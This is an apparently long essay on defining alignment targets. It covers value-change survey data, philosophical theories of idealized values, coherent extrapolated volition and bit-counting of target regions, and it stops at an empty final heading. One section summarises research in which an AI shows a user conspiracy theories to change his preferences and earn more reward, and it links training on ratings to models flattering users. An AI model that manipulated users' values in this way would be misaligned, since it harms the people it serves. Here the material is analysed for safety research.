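Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. In each of seven surveys, participants rated items such as an exciting life and family security, and Leijen and colleagues used these ratings to score nine of Schwartz's ten types of value. They then correlated each person's order of the nine types in 2008 with their order in 2020. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation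 was 0.61 and the median was 0.70, but a quarter of people were below 0.47.

For two orderings of nine items, a correlation of 0.70 means that roughly nine of the 36 pairs have changed order. Each swap of neighbours reverses one pair, so the typical participant's order in 2020 was about nine swaps away from their order in 2008. That is three swaps every four years, close to the rate in the ten-outcome example.

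Much of this movement is probably not lasting change. Leijen and colleagues measured how well people kept their positions relative to one another on each value. The average correlation was 0.53 between one survey and the next, one to three years later, and 0.44 over the full 12 years. If lasting, independent changes explained the 0.53, the correlation after six such intervals would be 0.53⁶, or about 0.02. The actual correlation was much higher, so most of the movement between surveys must be noise, including wavering that shows up within a week. If we treat the whole gap between 0.53 and a perfect correlation as noise, people's settled positions correlate at about 0.44/0.53 = 0.83 over 12 years.

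Young adults changed most. The average correlation between a person's rankings of their values across surveys was 0.48 for people born between 1980 and 1992, and 0.64 for those born between 1946 and 1964. The younger group came to care more about security, self-direction and other people's welfare, and less about excitement and social recognition. These figures come from one rich country and cover only the 24 per cent of the original sample who answered every survey.

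Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, analysed two longer German panels: 18 years of answers from 1,209 peace activists and sympathizers, and 26 years from a representative sample of 19,566 people. The participants were in their twenties, on average, when the surveys of their values began. All the values studied changed up to the age of 40, though more slowly than in childhood and adolescence. As people aged, they gave more weight to helping others and to order and tradition, and less to success and power.

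Research on attitudes shows a similar pattern. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) tested 183 questions that an American survey had asked the same people three times over four years. For 39 per cent of the questions, a model with no lasting change fitted the answers better than one in which people keep updating their views. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used longer panels and found lasting change on most of 428 measures. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues) put the average change in Lersch's study at only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, which would move someone from the 50th to the 53rd percentile on a bell curve. Its own analysis of 609 questions from five countries also found that lasting change is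 common but generally small.

A society's average values can change even if no individual's values do. In the Dutch study, no generation changed how much it valued pleasure and comfort over the 12 years, but each younger generation valued them more than the one before. The national average should therefore rise as younger people replace older ones.

Societies also move in different directions. *Worldwide divergence of values* reports that countries grew further apart on 27 of 40 survey values. *World Value Drift*, a blog post about that research, cites a 141 per cent rise in variation between countries' views on whether homosexuality is justifiable. *Cultural Churn* compares the whole value profiles of 71 countries between 1989 and 2022 and finds that some profiles were much less stable than others.

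Over a decade or two, the choice of date affects what the target contains but probably has little effect on its length. Specifying a new order for nine values takes at most 18.5 bits, and most of what friendship or security means to a person can stay the same. However, surveys of this kind can't easily detect changes in those meanings, and no panel survey goes back to 1800.

### An AI that can change the person

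"Do what she wants at the time" works well if the AI only responds to changes in what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if the AI can also cause those changes.

In a standard model, an AI observes a state s, takes an action a, reaches a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). An extended model adds a person's cognitive state θ, which covers everything in the person's mind that affects how they judge the AI's actions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and an action can change θ as well as s. Someone therefore has to choose which θ's reward function applies at each step before the AI can maximize total reward.

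In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob at first gives 10 points to a step in which the system leaves him alone and −100 to a step of conspiracy theories. One exposure turns him into a believer, who gives conspiracy theories 100 points and being left alone −100. If the system then leaves him alone for a step, he returns to his original state. Over ten steps, starting with the original Bob, the totals are:

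| Whose scores count | Always leave him alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |
| An equal average of the original Bob and the believer | −450 | 0 |

Leaving Bob alone is the best choice only under his initial scores. If each step is scored according to Bob's state at that step, the first exposure loses 100 points and each of the other nine gains 100, so converting him gives the higher total by the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible states of mind and a permanent change between them. If the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

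The system has even more freedom if it maximizes Bob's final scores, because the original Bob's objection no longer counts. Even with only one step, converting him earns 100 points instead of 10. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks roughly maximize a user's scores at each moment. They compare training language models on people's ratings of finished answers to using final scores, and this similarity may help explain why such models flatter their users.

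Relying on initial scores has its own problems. If Bob had started as a believer, the system would keep him one, and would convert him back if he ever stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A system that relies on initial scores can also change the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximizes his initial scores pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then gives every step −10.

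Averaging the two Bobs' preferences leaves the same gaps as Harsanyi's weighted sum, because the preferences don't determine the weights or a common scale. The system leaves Bob alone only if the original Bob gets more than about 65 per cent of the weight. If the original Bob could outweigh the believer's enthusiasm by exaggerating his objection, the believer could exaggerate in return, and neither would have a reason to stop.

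Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each has a serious weakness. Scoring by the values a person would have had without the AI still pushes Derek into poetry. Planning only one step ahead still favours clickbait, which pleases people briefly and disappoints them later. Forbidding any influence on the person rules out much of what a good teacher or therapist does. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. This protects both Bobs but forces the system to do nothing.

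A second story with the same scores suggests that no formula of this kind could be right in every case. Diana, tired and scrolling on her sofa, doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it has, she is full of energy and wants it to continue. Many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana. An objective based only on the scores has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so treating them differently requires a further judgement about which changes are legitimate.

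### A target that depends on the AI

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses "performative target shift" for cases in which an AI's actions change the values by which people will judge it. In Großmann's example, long contact with AI systems may make people more willing to let them act on their own. Better alignment might strengthen the effect. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that people are more likely to trust a well-aligned assistant, which then has more opportunity to shape their values.

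Let v(π) be the values that people will hold if the AI follows policy π. An AI that aims to satisfy people's later values succeeds if π satisfies v(π) well, and very different policies can do this. Bob ends up content whether the system never shows him conspiracy theories or always shows them, but his values differ between the two cases. Until the system acts, there is no fact about which of these two sets of values is the target.

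We could still count the bits in the function v, which gives the values that each policy would produce. With 1,000 possible policies and ten outcomes, a table of the resulting rankings takes at most about 21,800 bits. But the table contains up to 1,000 different rankings and doesn't specify which one to use, so it can't serve as a target.

An AI could also change human values so that they take fewer bits to describe. Suppose it persuaded everyone to want nothing except the next video. The premise that human values have a large description length would then be false, and the AI could satisfy the new values completely, yet most people today would call the outcome a catastrophe. The argument from that premise to danger therefore needs a target that the AI can't alter.

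*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging AI systems by how they influence people's preferences over time, and by whether that influence supports people's agency and long-term interests. On this view, developers need a ranking of outcomes and also a standard for judging changes in values, which someone still has to supply.

### Present values about how to change

People's present values could supply the standard for judging an AI's influence on them, because people already have views about how their values should change. Bob might welcome a good argument but object to a stream of videos that plays on his fears. If we judged the AI by the views Bob held before he met it, the standard would stay the same even if the AI changed his other values. Carroll and colleagues note that their reward functions can't represent such views directly, because the functions score the AI's actions and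 not changes from one state of mind to another. They suggest that a richer model could include these views.

This standard would be a definite object, at least for someone with definite views, but it could be long or short. Each ranking of ten outcomes allows nine swaps of neighbours, so a table of verdicts on every swap in every ranking has about 32.7 million yes-or-no entries. The rule "Accept any change that comes from true information without pressure" fits on one line for a reader who knows what counts as pressure. Most people have never thought about most of the changes they might undergo, so their own tables would have many gaps.

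But the standard stays fixed only because we have attached a date to it. After his conversion, Bob may regard the videos as his education and approve of the whole process. If we follow the earlier Bob instead, we assume that the earlier date has authority, which is what we were trying to establish. Present standards can also be bad. An AI that had adopted the views of most Europeans in 1800 might have blocked changes in attitudes to sex and religion that their descendants are glad of. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* makes a similar objection about individuals, who might miss transformative experiences if an AI held them to their current values.

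Appealing to present standards therefore shows that a fixed target is possible, but not why those standards should be the ones used.

### Which self has authority

Choosing one year out of 50 takes only 5.6 bits. The hard part is justifying the choice, a problem philosophers worked on long before anyone applied it to AI.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman, a socialist, who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He expects that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks the wife may reasonably feel that only the young man could release her from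 the promise, and that he is no longer there to do so.

An AI assistant could easily end up in the wife's position. The older man can reply that he is the one who will have to live without the land, and that he may have learned something since he was young. If he now knows that the peasants would lose the estate to a moneylender within a year, he has changed his mind because he learned something, and the young man would presumably have agreed with him. If he has become attached to his comforts, his new values have replaced the old ones, and they aren't better informed just because they came later.

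In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes choices that involve both learning and replacement. Paul argues that people who have never had a child can't know what having their own will be like for them, and that the experience may also change what they care about. Informed preferences are little help here, because people can get the missing information only through an experience that may change them. Many parents are glad afterwards, but that doesn't settle the matter, since Bob was glad too. Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience partly to discover who they will become. Although this gives a person a reason to try parenthood, it doesn't permit an AI to make the choice for them.

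In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves much like members of a group and combines their utilities in a weighted sum. No single time then has complete authority, but someone still has to choose the weights and the scale, as with the two Bobs. The future selves in the sum also depend on what the person, or an AI, decides to do now.

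Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that aggregating time-slices in this way ignores the practical unity that makes someone a single person rather than a series of moments. People make plans and commitments that are meant to hold when their feelings change. The young Russian signs his document to settle the question for the rest of his life, but weighting 50 years equally would count his decision as one year's preference out of 50.

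## Values defined by what people would want after reflection

The young Russian nobleman and the landowner he becomes might both accept the judgment of the man he would be if he knew all the relevant facts and had thought the matter through. Many philosophers treat the judgment of this imagined version of a person as authoritative about what that person really values, as do several proposals for an AI's goals. Idealized values are the values this imagined version would hold, and a reflection procedure is the process that leads to them from people's current values.

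A reflection procedure with a single definite result could settle much that people's present values leave vague. It might complete a woman's partial ranking, distinguish a real change of mind from an answer given when tired, and establish what a man who worries about ghosts would care about if he stopped believing in them.

### Ideal advisors

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, vividly imagines everyone's experiences, has no personal stake or passions, thinks consistently, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth wanted the same answer to hold for everybody, so the theory doesn't start from any one person's values.

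Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of them would want their actual, uninformed self to want. It matters that the informed version is advising the actual person, because someone who knows a whole city doesn't need a map but would want their uninformed self to carry one. David Lewis argued in 1989 that something is a value if we would want to desire it after imagining it as fully as possible.

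Simple examples show the appeal of these theories. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would fail. Another person has no desire for pineapple but would love it after one bite. In both cases, what the person wants now differs from what would be good for them.

### Extrapolating everyone at once

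*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied the idea to all of humanity. The essay begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's wish for box B his volition, because Fred would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was.

In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and that someone has to stop him. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. It also finds that Fred hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that this hope would grow stronger over the years. If he hated less, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

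Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. An AI would act on it only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. The AI would use three rough measures to decide how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when a man would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today.

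Agreement in this scheme depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. It also takes more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this probably justifies stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake.

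These rules are guesses, and Yudkowsky decided while writing the essay that most of them don't belong in the first version of the AI. That version should instead work out what procedure people would want after reflection and replace itself with that, so the programmers' procedure only has to be good enough to find a better one.

Yudkowsky's belief that human values are complex is a large part of the case for this indirect approach. If human psychology has 245 separate drives and programmers copy only ten of them into an AI as commandments, the AI will ignore the other 235. A procedure that takes whole people as its input doesn't require anyone to list their drives first.

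### From a phrase to a program

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good its author would judge that world to be after an idealized process of reflection. The original wording is about 80 characters long, or roughly 650 bits, but it doesn't specify what "idealized" means.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to define mathematically what people would want after reflection. He believes the proposal was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he doesn't claim to have solved the problem of controlling AI.

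The proposal defines an AI's goal by starting with detailed recordings of one person's brain. An exhaustive search finds a mathematical model that explains the recordings, and the definition places the person simulated by this model in an environment with unlimited computing power. There the person can make pleasant surroundings, create colleagues, and think for as long as necessary. They can also simulate the outside world, including the AI. At the end they output a number, and the AI's only goal is to make that number as high as possible.

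No real computer could run this definition. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, one commenter points out that the AI only needs to reason about what running it would produce. Anyone can know that the trillionth prime is odd without finding it, and an AI might be just as confident that a decent person would still oppose torture after a century of thought. Another commenter worries that a simulated person with total control of their surroundings might get absorbed in pleasure and never finish the task, or that small early decisions might change the result.

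One clever objection uses a cryptographic hash, a code computed from a file that nobody can feasibly turn back into the file. A definition could contain the hash of the brain recordings instead of the recordings themselves, and begin with an exhaustive search for the recordings that match it. If the hash is long enough to avoid false matches, this definition picks out the same person and so the same values. But an AI that had only this definition could not work out that the person opposes torture. An AI that can also watch or question people is better placed, but it then relies on evidence from outside the definition. Two definitions can therefore specify the same values in a similar number of bits even though only one of them is useful.

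In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson wrote out a later scheme of this kind in full mathematical notation. It relies, roughly, on the answer a person would have given if asked a different question.

### What reflection does to the count

Let p be a complete description of the people, R the reflection procedure, and e everything R gives them along the way, such as facts, books and experiences. If R finishes with a definite set of idealized values v\*, then

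K(v\*) ≤ K(p) + K(R) + K(e) + c

by the same reasoning as for a generator of values and a person's experience.

For one person, we can use the figure of 8,000 terabytes for a simulated brain, which is 6.4 × 10¹⁶ bits. Suppose R takes a million bits and e is a library of 10¹⁵ bits. The limit is then about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ bits. If the AI already has the data on the person and the library, only the procedure remains:

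K(v\* | p, e) ≤ K(R) + c

That is about a million bits, or 65 billion times fewer. The procedure works as a pointer, and adding people to p doesn't make it longer.

Both formulas give upper limits, and the description of the idealized values could be far shorter. If reflection convinced everyone that only happiness matters, one line would describe those values to a reader who knows what happiness is. Yudkowsky thinks it quite unlikely that a grand unifying theory of value exists. Reflection could also make the description of people's values longer, since somebody who has read a whole library may care about distinctions they couldn't draw before.

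A limit on running time changes the result again. If a program has to finish on a real computer, it can neither simulate a person thinking for a century nor re-run evolution. The short definition is then useful only to an AI that can predict the outcome with less computation. None of this contradicts Yudkowsky's thesis about complexity, which concerns only direct specifications.

The program's random seeds also add bits. Yudkowsky jokes about setting them by rolling thirteen six-sided dice, which would supply 13 × log₂ 6 ≈ 33.6 bits. These bits belong in e. They contain no information about anyone's values, but they could change the result if the extrapolation is sensitive to small differences.

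### Why defer to an idealized self?

A short definition of values doesn't help if it defines the wrong thing. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asks what gives the idealized person's desires any authority. He compares idealization to checking the time. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time, which the watch might get wrong. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, changing the battery would be pointless.

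Ideal-advisor theories usually hold that desires make things good for a person, rather than detect goodness that is already there. Sobel presents, and tries to answer, Enoch's argument that such theories face a dilemma. If they rely on actual desires, they imply that the doomed marriage is good for the woman. If they rely on idealized desires, the only good reason for idealizing seems to be that informed people are better at detecting what is good, and accepting that reason means abandoning the theory.

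Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture isn't really a desire for the thing itself. The woman wants the marriage she imagines, and the one on offer is different. Information therefore lets her desires respond to what they are about, rather than correcting them by an outside standard. Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have the taster rinse between samples, vary the order, and make sure the taster is equally hungry each time. They can justify each step without knowing which flavour will win.

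Sobel also doubts that philosophers invented full information to get the answers they already wanted, because nobody can say with much confidence what a fully informed person would want. Enoch concedes that the objection doesn't damage theories that openly revise our ordinary idea of value, and Sobel points out that Brandt, Railton and Lewis offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

This is a good defence of giving people facts, but reflection procedures usually have to do more than that. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists eight people whose present attitudes seem mistaken. Alfred wants to make his puppy happy, which is actually an unconscious robot. Sobel's reply fits Alfred, but it doesn't fit Harriet, who wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Nor does it fit Giovanni, who thinks that people must ruin an expensive suit to save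 a drowning child but may buy one instead of saving a distant child, and who sees no important difference between the two cases. Giovanni has to give up one of these beliefs, and he might not know which even if he knew every fact.

Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in a slot reserved for its goals. We could make Clippy smarter and better informed, then check the slot to confirm that its values hadn't changed. But we wouldn't need idealization to find out what Clippy values, because we could read the slot. People have no such slot, and if a person's values are whatever the reflection procedure produces, we can't require the procedure to leave those values unchanged.

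### Whether one mind can compare every life

Full information is also hard to supply. In the 1990s Sobel, Connie Rosati and other philosophers argued that no single person could know what all their possible lives would be like. In Sobel's example, someone tries to compare every first kiss they might have had. After experiencing a few, they can no longer experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone. Similarly, someone who knows about the alternatives can't experience a life whose character depends on not knowing about them.

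Wiping the judge's memory between lives would let them experience each one fresh, but they would eventually have to remember all the lives together to compare them. Someone with a thousand lifetimes of memories may be a poor judge of how any one life felt from inside. Rosati also asks why the preferences of someone changed this much should have authority over the person who has to live the life. Sobel still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible account of well-being, but doesn't claim to have answered every objection to them.

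Carlsmith imagines the fully informed version of himself as "galaxy Joe", a being with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. The machines compute something that probably isn't conscious, and that galaxy Joe can't explain but compares to abstract jazz. Ordinary Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe gravely tells him that this would be a terrible mistake.

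By hypothesis, Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process, but that doesn't settle whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone mad. We could also ask what an ant would want if it had full information, and few people would think the resulting godlike being had discovered what the ant really values.

### Eight choices and 256 procedures

Even the designer of a modest reflection procedure has to make decisions. Suppose there are eight yes-or-no questions:

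- Does the person learn all the facts before hearing any moral arguments?
- Does the person reflect in company?
- Does the person read books that tend to change their readers' values?
- Does the person try experiences that tend to do the same?
- May the person become more intelligent than any human being?
- When a desire conflicts with a wish not to have it, does the wish win?
- When a principle conflicts with an intuition about a case, does the principle win?
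- Does the reflection stop on a fixed date?

Carlsmith imagines a novel that reliably turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too might call it brainwashing, while the egoist she would become would call it a revelation. His second example, a machine that produces bliss, raises the same difficulty if regular users come to regard time in it as the highest good.

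One natural but imperfect test of an influence is whether it depends on its content. If a pattern of pixels could persuade people of anything, we have reason to distrust it. But the egoist novel passes this test, since it works only because of what it says. People's love for their home town fails it, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, yet few of us want to eliminate that love.

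Eight yes-or-no answers give 2⁸ = 256 procedures, so choosing one takes 8 bits. That is less than 0.001% of a million-bit description of R. Yet the 256 procedures might produce 256 different rankings of the outcomes A to J. In that case, an AI that knew everything about the person could narrow the 3,628,800 possible rankings only to 256, which would provide about 13.8 of the 21.8 bits needed to pick one. Whoever designed the procedure would have to supply the other 8.

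Some of those bits may be well justified. Sobel's argument supports any step that gives the person a more accurate picture of the options. If it settled two of the eight questions, 64 procedures and 6 bits would remain. The procedures could also agree on much of the ranking. Suppose all 256 rank the same five pairs of outcomes in the same order and differ only within pairs. Then 16.8 bits of the result are the same whichever procedure we choose.

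Experiments suggest that the order of reflection matters, even for experts. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that professional philosophers' verdicts on moral dilemmas depended on which dilemma they saw first, about as much as other people's did. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a follow-up, asking participants to reflect carefully before answering didn't remove the effect. These experiments took only minutes, so they can't show that the differences would last through much longer reflection, but they do show that training in moral philosophy is not enough to remove them.

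### Letting people choose their own procedure

The person whose values are at stake is the obvious one to answer the eight questions. This fits the spirit of Yudkowsky's proposal, which is to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want. Carlsmith gives three reasons why asking that person may not be enough.

People can be as conflicted about how to reflect as about anything else, and then they need a procedure for choosing a procedure. Similarly, if a committee can't agree on a voting system, telling it to decide by voting under the best system doesn't help, because its members disagree about which system is best. Someone's answer might also depend on the weather or what they had for breakfast.

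If people do have a clear preference about their own desires, it isn't obvious why it should override the rest of what they care about. Harriet's wish to be rid of her sadism is one desire and the sadism is another. Most of us want the wish to override the sadism, but the fact that it is a desire about a desire doesn't explain why it should.

Finally, people can choose a bad procedure for reflection. Some would pick one that locks in their current beliefs before they learn anything that might overturn them. Rejecting that choice because they wouldn't make it if they were wiser makes the definition circular, since the procedure's authority then depends on the idealized preferences it was meant to define.

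It might be acceptable to justify a procedure circularly, by requiring that anyone who goes through it ends up endorsing it. Carlsmith objects that this requirement is too easy to satisfy. If a procedure makes someone want paperclips, they will probably approve of it for doing so. In the worked example, all 256 procedures could pass, which would leave us no closer to choosing one.

The test can also fail in the other direction. Suppose, as a simple model, that each of the 256 graduates recommends one of the 256 procedures at random. On average one procedure recommends itself, but there is a 37 per cent chance that none does. If we start with any procedure and keep following the recommendations, we settle on a single procedure only about 8 per cent of the time. Otherwise we go round a loop of two or more procedures. Real recommendations wouldn't be random, but nothing guarantees that they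 would lead to exactly one stable answer.

It is also hard to say when reflection should end. Suppose we define a man's values as whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking every step. Carlsmith asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. Any stopping point looks arbitrary, because a longer process might have caught another mistake.

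Defining the target as the view that the man would never again abandon avoids a deadline, but a program that prints his values has to stop at some point, and no general method can tell it whether he would change his mind later. We could add to the description the year he settles on that view, which takes only 20 bits if it is one of the first million years. But we would have to know his final view to know which year to pick.

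### Replies and the problem of passivity

Some defenders of idealization accept that it won't define values perfectly but still think it is useful. One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggests taking small steps, each of which people can endorse before they take the next. The early steps might remove the risk of extinction and give people time to think. The reader admits that even these steps involve value judgements, and that people will later face hard questions about which kind of idealization is best.

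Yudkowsky expects that different starting procedures may lead to different stable endpoints, each the best by its own standard. He is happy with this as long as every endpoint is a nice place to live. He also considers a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and give one bit of input, yes or no. The judge's veto could prevent a catastrophe, but an American judge from 1800 might have vetoed the world of 2000. Yudkowsky is unsure whether the design would need such a judge.

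The indeterminacy may not matter much in practice. Carlsmith points out that some people really are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes. Similarly, hardly any of a person's plausible idealized selves will want to fill the universe with helium or spend their lives eating bricks. Where all of them agree, the person has good reason to take their view seriously. On this reply, part of the target is fixed, and how much depends on how widely the idealized selves differ.

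Carlsmith has a further objection that would apply even if every procedure gave the same answer. Suppose that what is good for us is whatever we would believe to be good if we had full information, and a woman who has full information wonders whether pleasure is good. Since she already has all the information, she can only ask herself whether she believes pleasure is good, which is the question she started with. She has to make up her mind, and Carlsmith uses "passivity" to mean treating her values as something to find out instead.

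A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self. What he would become under certain conditions is a fact about him, and he has to choose how to respond to it. Carlsmith still consults imaginary, better-informed versions of himself, but treats them as advisors he is free to ignore.

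If Carlsmith is right, some of the missing bits don't exist yet. A complete record of the friend's brain might determine what he would choose in every possible situation, but he would still have to decide which of those choices count as his values. An AI that decided for him would not be discovering something he already wanted.

### Whether different people would agree

Humanity's values would be much simpler to count if everyone's reflection led to the same ranking of the ten outcomes. A list of 8.2 billion idealized rankings would then need only one 21.8-bit ranking and an instruction to repeat it. Every aggregation rule that respects unanimity would also give the same result. If people ended up in five schools of thought instead, recording each person's school would take up to 2.3 bits, or 1.9 × 10¹⁰ bits for everyone, and somebody would still have to combine the five rankings.

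Reflection might lead people to agree, because they share most of their psychology, many moral disputes depend partly on disputed facts, and reflection should at least remove factual mistakes. It might also lead everybody to moral truths, if there are any that careful thinkers can discover. Yudkowsky doesn't assume that people will agree, even though his proposal uses the word "coherent". He later explained that the AI should act only on the parts of people's reflective wishes that do cohere, and keep options open where their reflection could go several ways.

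William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more pessimistic in *Better Futures*, a series of essays published in 2025. They argue that people today may seem to agree more than they do, because health, wealth and peace are useful for almost any purpose. People in a far richer civilization could pursue their ultimate aims directly, and those aims may differ widely. If there are no moral facts, people who start with different values have no strong reason to end up with the same ones, and even if there are, people might learn them and not care enough to act on them.

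Experiments in public deliberation show both convergence and divergence. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought together a representative sample of more than 500 American voters for a long weekend of discussion. The voters received balanced briefing materials and could question experts. Afterwards, Republicans and Democrats were closer together on many of the most divisive policies and liked each other more. A control group answered the same survey questions without taking part in the discussion.

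David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie got the opposite result in Colorado. They had about 60 people discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups, each drawn from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. Members of each group came to agree more with one another, but the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, so the views of people from the two cities ended up further apart.

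The two experiments differed in several ways, including the briefing materials and the moderators, but an important difference was who talked to whom. The designer of the procedure chooses this, much as they choose whether people reflect alone or with others. A weekend of discussion is also far from idealized reflection, and the participants were mostly judging policies, and such judgments depend on facts as well as values.

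Professional philosophers have had much longer to think, but decades of reading the same arguments haven't brought them to a single view. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers found them split roughly evenly among consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, deontology, which emphasizes duties, and virtue ethics, which emphasizes character. Philosophers may exaggerate their differences, since they build careers on them, and followers of all three theories agree about most everyday cases.

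MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in bargaining than in agreement. Groups with different aims could trade, each giving up what matters less to it for what matters more, and all might get most of what they want. The result would depend on how much power each group had at the start and whether any could gain by making threats. People's idealized values don't determine either of these, so defining the target by such a bargain also requires information about the distribution of power and the rules for using it.

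## How close to the target is close enough

An AI could miss someone's exact values, even their idealized ones, and still produce a future they would be glad to live in. If so, the developers' target is a region containing every set of values close enough to produce such a future, rather than a single point.

### Bits for a region

Let p be the probability that an AI's values would fall inside the region if nobody tried to steer them there. Hitting the region then takes

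−log₂ p

bits, because each bit of steering can halve the remaining possibilities. A region with a probability of one in eight takes three halvings, or 3 bits. If every ranking of the outcomes A to J is equally likely, the numbers are:

| What the AI has to get right | Acceptable rankings | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The full ranking | 1 | 21.8 |
| The top three, in order | 5,040 | 9.5 |
| The top three, in any order | 30,240 | 6.9 |
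| The top outcome | 362,880 | 3.3 |
| Any of five good outcomes at the top | 1,814,400 | 1 |

An AI that can always bring about its first choice needs to know only which outcome that is. The other 18.5 bits rank the remaining outcomes, and they matter only if the AI might have to settle for one of those.

The probability p comes from a prior, which assigns a probability to each set of values that the AI might end up with. Someone has to choose this prior, as well as whose values to count, when, and after what reflection. Treating all rankings as equally likely is only one option. If training on human text leads half of all AIs to put A first, getting A to the top takes 1 bit. If a quirk of training leads only one AI in 1,000 to do so, it takes about 10 bits. The person and the tolerance are the same in both cases, so the number of bits depends on how people build AI as well as on what they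 value.

Hitting a region of acceptable values can take far less information than describing any exact target in it. Suppose coin tosses produce the AI's program, and every acceptable set of values takes 8,000 bits to describe. If there are 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ such sets, their combined probability is about 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, so hitting the region takes about 2,000 bits. A region can also be easy to hit but very hard to describe. If we pick half of the 3,628,800 possible rankings of ten items at random as acceptable, specifying which ones takes about 3.6 million bits, but a random guess succeeds half the time.

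### Acceptable to anyone or to everyone

People who disagree have different regions, and somebody has to decide how to combine them. Suppose five people have five different favourites among the ten outcomes, and each accepts only rankings with their own favourite at the top. A random ranking satisfies one of them half the time, so satisfying at least one person takes 1 bit. No ranking satisfies all five, however many bits are used to specify it.

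If each of the five people would settle for having their favourite in the top five, a ranking satisfies everyone when the five favourites fill those places. One in 252 rankings of the ten options does this, so specifying the target takes about 8 bits. Adding a sixth person with a different favourite would again leave no ranking that satisfies everyone.

Large populations make unanimity much harder. If each person independently rejects 1 per cent of the rankings, we should expect only one of the 3,628,800 to survive after about 1,500 people. But if everyone rejects the same 1 per cent, the other 99 per cent survive however many people there are, and hitting that region takes about 0.01 bits. Real people are somewhere in between, since nearly everybody would reject a future of universal torture.

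Specifying a future that satisfies at least one person takes little information, but this isn't reassuring, because that person may be a sadist. Requiring everyone's approval would rule out the sadist's favourite future, but it would also let the sadist veto the futures that everyone else prefers.

Nayebi instead applies the tolerance to how closely the agents must agree. Loosening that tolerance, ε, from 0.01 to 0.1 only halves the lower bound on how much they must communicate.

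### Whether a small error can ruin everything

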